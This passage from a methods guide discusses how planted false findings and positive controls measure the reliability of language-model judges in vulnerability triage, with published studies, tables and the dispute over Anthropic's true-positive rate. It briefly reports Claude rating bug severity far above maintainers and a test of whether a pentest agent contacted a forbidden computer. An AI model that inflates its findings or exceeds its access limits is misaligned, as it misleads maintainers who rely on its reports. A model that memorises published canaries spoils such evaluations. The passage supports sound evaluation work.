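The judges that accepted most invalid programming comments pose a different problem, because nearly all of them err toward acceptance. Jain and colleagues tried to offset this with a minority veto, which marks a comment as invalid if at least 4 of the 14 judges reject it. They tested how well the veto estimated the share of valid comments from each of six models that wrote them. The largest error was 17.6 percentage points for the worst single judge. After they repaired many of the missing verdicts, the largest error was 4.8 points for a majority vote and 2.8 for the veto.

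The veto was much less accurate on individual comments. It accepted 95.5% of the valid ones and 69% of the invalid ones, while a majority vote accepted 81% of the invalid ones. A confirmation from the veto therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. The estimated shares were accurate because the errors nearly cancelled. Out of 1,000 comments with 76 invalid ones, the veto would wrongly accept about 53 and wrongly reject about 42. In a batch where most findings are false, the errors would not cancel. Finding that four votes was the best threshold also required labelled comments, and no threshold could catch the invalid comments that every judge accepted, which were about a quarter of all invalid comments.

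The regression correction jointly estimates the judges' error rates and the share of valid comments. It applies the equation behind the prevalence correction to each pair of a judge and a comment-writing model, so 14 judges and 14 writers give 196 equations with 42 unknowns. It then finds the values that fit best, with a penalty for departing from human labels. The penalty is heaviest for the judges' ability to reject invalid comments, which canaries also measure.

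Without labels, the method's largest error was 15.8 points, because the best fit tended to reproduce the judges' own bias. With one writer's comments labelled, the method matched the best vote, and with five its error fell to 1.2 points. Jain and colleagues present this as a twofold improvement on the veto, but the comparison favours the regression. Using five of the six labelled sets leaves only one for testing, so the 1.2 is an average of single errors, whereas the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six.

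The five sets also held about 5,000 labelled comments, far more than anyone would plant in a triage batch. The method assumes that each judge makes errors at the same rate regardless of who wrote the comment, a form of exchangeability. Like the batch-wide discount, it estimates how many findings are false but not which ones.

### When losing a true finding costs most

Discounting confirmations makes sense when false findings are the main concern, but in some batches losing a true finding is much worse than spending an hour on a false one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, studied this problem for AI-written mathematical proofs, where valid solutions to hard problems are rare. They cap the share of valid solutions that a judge may reject, then look for the judge that rejects the most invalid ones within that cap.

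"Canary Findings in Language-Model Triage" also measures human work as the number of findings someone has to review for each true one kept, which is one divided by precision. In the illustration, this number is 1.33, because the maintainer would review 80 findings to get 60 true ones. If only one candidate in a hundred were true, she would have to review 17.5 findings for each true one with the same model.

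Their system, OSVerify, has a language model split a proof into parts and list possible errors in each. A second step judges every proposed error up to 16 times, and the system rejects the proof if enough of those votes call any one error serious. In one test, they set the cut-off on 100 proofs known to be valid, using a statistical rule that keeps the rejection rate for valid proofs under the cap with 90% confidence. They then tried the cut-off on new proofs, alongside a simple vote of 16 judgments on the whole proof:

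| Cap on valid proofs rejected | Method | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Simple vote | 0 of 50 | 0 of 58 |
| 5% | OSVerify | 2 of 50 | 45 of 58 |
| 10% | Simple vote | 1 of 50 | 17 of 58 |
| 10% | OSVerify | 3 of 50 | 47 of 58 |

Under the 5% cap, the simple vote could not reject anything, because too many known-valid proofs received 16 votes against them. Checking for one specific error at a time worked much better with the same model, gpt-oss-120b.

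A veto can fail badly under such a cap. Nie and colleagues also tried rejecting a proof if any one of 16 judgments went against it. On two of their three problem sets, this rule exceeded even a 10% cap with both models tested. The veto helped with the programming comments because those judges hardly ever objected, but the proof judges objected often enough that some valid proofs nearly always received at least one vote against them.

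A maintainer can borrow the method for choosing the cut-off, which uses only known-true items, so in her case the positive controls. The most cautious version rejects a candidate only if it draws more votes against it than any of the controls did. To guarantee a cap with 90% confidence, she needs enough controls that:

(1 − cap)^(number of controls) ≤ 0.10

A 10% cap therefore needs at least 22 positive controls and a 5% cap at least 45, so the 20 in the illustration are two too few even for the 10% cap. The canaries then show how many false findings still get past the cut-off, and so how much she will have to review under the cap.

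## How to report canary results

The developer who has to fix the confirmed findings has usually not seen the canaries, the prompt or the rejected reports, and so depends on what the maintainer writes down. For the batch of 200 candidates, about 100 words and a small table are enough:

> Model M (1 December version, prompt 7, no web access) judged 260 items in one session: 200 candidates, 40 canaries and 20 positive controls. Half the canaries cited invented functions, and the other half drew wrong conclusions from true facts. The maintainer checked each canary against the source code, put all items into one format and kept the answer key offline. On 30 November she had decided to void the batch if the model confirmed 8 or more canaries, and otherwise to discount the confirmed candidates by likelihood ratio. The model confirmed 6 canaries and 80 candidates. After the discount, about 60 of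 those 80 candidates are probably true (32 to 71, if the canaries resemble the false candidates in the batch).

| | Items | Confirmed | Rejected | Undecided | Share confirmed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 200 | 80 | 120 | 0 | 40% |
| Canaries, invented function | 20 | 1 | 19 | 0 | 5% (1–24%) |
| Canaries, wrong conclusion | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 25% (11–47%) |
| All canaries | 40 | 6 | 34 | 0 | 15% (7–29%) |
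| Positive controls | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 90% (70–97%) |

Suppose a researcher reports that the model confirmed 80 vulnerabilities and no canaries. About 20 of those 80 findings could still be false. If she planted only five canaries, all citing invented functions, a model that confirms 5% of such canaries would reject all five 77% of the time.

Rejecting all five canaries is compatible with a confirmation rate as high as 45%. At that rate, the model would confirm 90 of 200 false findings. It confirmed only 80, so the canaries don't rule out that every finding on the list is false. "No canaries confirmed" would also be true if the model had left all five undecided, or if two earlier batches had failed and the report included only the third.

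### What to include

No standard for canary results seems to exist, so this list is a recommendation:

- Canaries confirmed and planted, as counts with an interval. None of 5 and none of 100 are both 0%, but the second result rules out any rate above about 3%. If some canaries are variants of each other, the interval should allow for that.
- Results by type and difficulty. A reader whose false reports are mostly wrong conclusions should expect a rate nearer 25% than 15%. Each group needs its own count, which would have cleared up the puzzling percentages from the Kitchen Loop.
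- The positive controls confirmed, to expose a model that rejects nearly everything.
- The treatment of undecided verdicts. In the earlier example of 20 canaries with 4 confirmed and 3 undecided, the rate rises from 20% to 24% if she leaves the undecided ones out, and to 35% if she counts them as failures.
- How she made the canaries, proved them false and concealed them. Readers need this to judge exchangeability, which no interval covers.
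- The planted items' share of the batch, here 60 of 260, or 23%. A large share could have changed the model's other verdicts.
- The model version, prompt, tools and batch size. As AWS's tests showed, a stricter prompt alone can change both error rates sharply.
- The discount rule and when she fixed it. In this batch, the decoy bound gives at least 50 true findings, the ratio with shrinkage about 58, and the prevalence correction 60. A voiding threshold of 6 instead of 8 would have discarded the batch. Someone who picks the rule afterwards can pick the answer.
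- The findings before and after the discount, so that a reader who disagrees with the rule can apply another one.

### Two published examples

In March 2026, researchers at the think tank RAND released software that automates some of this. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tests for model judges. In the label-flip test, which is the closest to a canary, a model rewrites an answer so that the correct verdict changes, and the judge should change its verdict too. Other tests alter only the layout, wording or length, and the verdict should stay the same.

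The software was tried on four judges and four public benchmarks. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about the misuse of AI, the worst judge gave the expected verdict on 3 of the 10 flipped answers (30%) and the best on 7 (70%). With only ten answers, that gap could easily be due to chance.

The tables give the mean, standard deviation, and lowest and highest scores across the four judges, but no confidence intervals. A reader could mistake the standard deviation, which shows how much the judges differ, for the uncertainty in each score. On a second benchmark, HarmBench, the lowest label-flip score is 53.33%, which ten yes-or-no verdicts can't produce. It would fit 8 out of 15, and publishing the counts would show whether that is correct.

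The results for AgentHarm, a benchmark for AI agents, are more informative because they separate the two kinds of error. The judges read 16 transcripts altered to break a rule and 16 altered to comply with it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same overall score, 26 of 32 correct, but Opus missed 5 violations and wrongly flagged 1 compliant transcript, while Gemini missed 2 and wrongly flagged 4.

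Dev and colleagues also report that human reviewers had to repair at least one message in 14 of the 16 rule-breaking transcripts, but in only 2 of the 16 compliant ones. They attribute the faults mainly to the safety guardrails of the model that wrote the alterations. Anyone who uses the software without such a review should therefore expect some faulty test items.

When the correct answers also come from a model, readers need to know whether a person has checked them. Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, handles this well. He tested an AI agent that attacks practice websites and reports their vulnerabilities. In half of the 20 runs, a second model, the verifier, reviewed each finding before it went into the agent's report. He chose the design and the statistical tests before the first run.

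The median precision was 47% with the verifier and 35% without it. Another model made the judgments behind these figures and was not told which runs had used the verifier. In the table, Moutesidis labels the result "preliminary support" and notes that a human check is pending.

He had reason to be careful. In an earlier trial, his grading tool had shown the judge only a summary of each finding's evidence, and the judge marked findings as false when their proof was stored elsewhere. This briefly made the version of the agent with all its safeguards look like the worst of five.

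In a second study, with 40 runs, the full system kept 76 of the 81 findings that the judge considered true, or 93.8%. Moutesidis had promised to show with 95% confidence that it kept at least 90%. The lower bound was 87.5%, so he reported that the system had missed the target. The same table shows that the system caught only 23% of the false findings. A finding that passes therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, which readers couldn't calculate from the 93.8% alone.

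Two smaller details of Moutesidis's reporting are worth copying. He first reported that the agent contacted a forbidden computer in 0 of 15 trial runs, but one run had not been measured, so he corrected the count to 0 of 14, with one unknown. A canary verdict lost to a crash should likewise be reported as unknown and left out of the total. He also had to add a safety instruction to the prompt after run 11 of the 20-run study, so he logged the change and reported the main result separately for the runs before and after it. A maintainer who has to change her discount rule midway can do the same.

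### The dispute over Anthropic's true-positive rate

Companies that scan software often publish a precision figure, which means little unless they say which findings they counted. Leano (2026), in *Xint's False Positive Rate*, reports these counts for his company's own product. The product flagged 411 possible flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL and rated 17 as critical. A researcher reproduced 14 of the 17, so the false-positive rate was 18%. Leano acknowledges that the rate may differ for less severe findings. From these counts, readers can calculate a 95% interval of 6% to 41%, so this scan alone does not establish his headline claim of a rate below 25%.

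Anthropic's figure is more contested. Anthropic (2026) runs a public dashboard of the flaws that Claude has found in open-source software. On 2 November it gave a true-positive rate of 94.2%, along with counts that put the rate in context:

| Counts | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 6,376 of 37,966 | 17% | Candidates that outside security firms had reviewed |
| 6,009 of 6,376 | 94.2% | Reviewed findings that the firms judged to be real |
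| 3,225 of 5,087 | 63% | Findings sent to maintainers without that independent check |
| 629 of 5,087 | 12% | Findings sent to maintainers that they had since patched |

The 94.2% applies only to the reviewed findings. The firms prioritized severe flaws for review, so the rate for the other 31,590 findings could be quite different. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says there are too few people to review every finding.

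Anthropic also defines "true" broadly. A finding counts if the reviewing firm decided that the bug was real, even if somebody had already reported it or the software's maintainers are unlikely to fix it. The company discloses this and warns that the firms may sometimes be wrong. It considers the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact.

The most persistent critic is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information and so has a commercial interest in the debate. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that the rate had risen from 90.8% in May. Over the same period, Anthropic's ledger of individual findings accumulated about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawals, but only 217 fixes. Garrity asks how the rate accounts for these.

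Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second entry for a bug that Claude had already found, so the bug can still be real. A withdrawn finding may have been a mistake, repeated a known issue, or received a new entry after an edit. The ledger gives no reason when Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing its details, so outsiders can't tell how many of these were false. In the worst case, where all 419 were false and the firms had confirmed every one, the rate would fall to 87.7%.

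Garrity's denominators are open to question too. He divides the duplicates by all 37,966 candidates and gets 4.4%. But only the ledger marks duplicates, and they make up about 23% of its 7,349 entries, so he understates his own point. He also compares 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, although maintainers have never received most of those candidates. His 217 comes from ledger entries, whereas the dashboard shows 629 patches. The reason for the gap is unclear.

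The curl project judged most of its 45 OSS Scanner reports to be real bugs but few to be vulnerabilities, which does not contradict the 94.2%. These reports go out without human review (Anthropic, *OSS Scanner*, 2026), and the scanner had rated 44 of them low in severity. The curl project had also recently raised its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities, according to daniel.haxx.se, so it might have accepted more of them earlier in the year.

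VulnCheck published its own curl figures when the curl project was still reviewing the reports. The project had rejected 19 of the 34 reports, confirmed 6 and not yet decided on 9. It had therefore confirmed 18% of all the reports, or 24% of those it had decided. If all nine undecided reports had turned out to be vulnerabilities, the confirmed share of all the reports would have been 44%.

An earlier check of the scanner's severe findings is similarly ambiguous. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that testers assessed 97 of these findings. Anthropic said 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and 1 was invalid. The success rate is 88% if only the 85 count, and 99% if the duplicates count too.

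Real flaws can also be less serious than Claude suggests. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

The 94.2% is therefore believable as the share of reviewed findings that describe real bugs. Many readers would take "true positive" to mean a new vulnerability that a maintainer would want to fix, and the 94.2% does not measure that. The figure also depends on the firms' own accuracy, which canaries could test. Anthropic could slip 100 false findings into the firms' queues and publish how many they confirm. Since the firms try to reproduce every issue, ordinary bugs presented as security holes would be a better test than invented crashes.

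### Publishing canaries without spoiling them

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust its results without releasing the details. A reader could make the same complaint about a maintainer who keeps her canaries secret, because nobody else can check that they were false or realistic. But if she publishes them, they may end up in the training data of later models, which could then reject them from memory. She has several ways to reduce this conflict:

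| What she releases | What others can check | What remains a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The canaries, once she has retired them | Whether each one was false and realistic | Later models may learn the patterns she uses |
| The method or program that makes them | Whether the method works, by making new ones | Nobody can inspect the canaries she actually used |
| A digital fingerprint now and the canaries later | Whether she changed anything after seeing the verdicts | Nobody can judge their quality until the release |
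| The canaries, privately, to an outside reviewer | Whatever the reviewer reports | Readers have to trust the reviewer |

Releasing retired canaries is the best default, because researchers should not reuse them anyway. Releasing only the method is weaker, because others may not be able to reproduce the test from it. For example, RAND's software is public, but running it again would not reproduce the AgentHarm test, because people rewrote parts of many transcripts. Publishing the corrected transcripts as well would solve this.

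The fingerprint costs almost nothing and works with any of the other options. Anthropic uses one for its vulnerability reports. A hash function turns a file into a short code, and in practice nobody can find a different file with the same code. The maintainer could use it like this:

1. Before the triage, she puts the canaries, the answer key, the proof that each canary is false and the discount rule into one file, along with a long random number.
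2. She publishes the file's hash.
3. After retiring the canaries, she releases the file.
4. Anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches.

The random number prevents guessing. If the file listed only which 5 of 20 findings were canaries, a computer could hash all 15,504 possible lists almost instantly and find the right one.

The maintainer should also post her hash somewhere that records the date independently, so that readers don't have to rely on her own records. The commitment dates in Anthropic's ledger come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared there. The maintainer could still cheat by publishing hashes for several answer keys and later revealing only the one that gives the best results. Anthropic never removes a hash from its ledger, so the hashes of unrevealed keys stay visible, and a maintainer could adopt the same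 rule.

Every published canary about software security should carry a clear label saying that it is false. Otherwise, somebody may copy it into a vulnerability database, as happened with the invented SQLite flaws. Positive controls that describe unpatched flaws should stay private until users have had time to install a fix.
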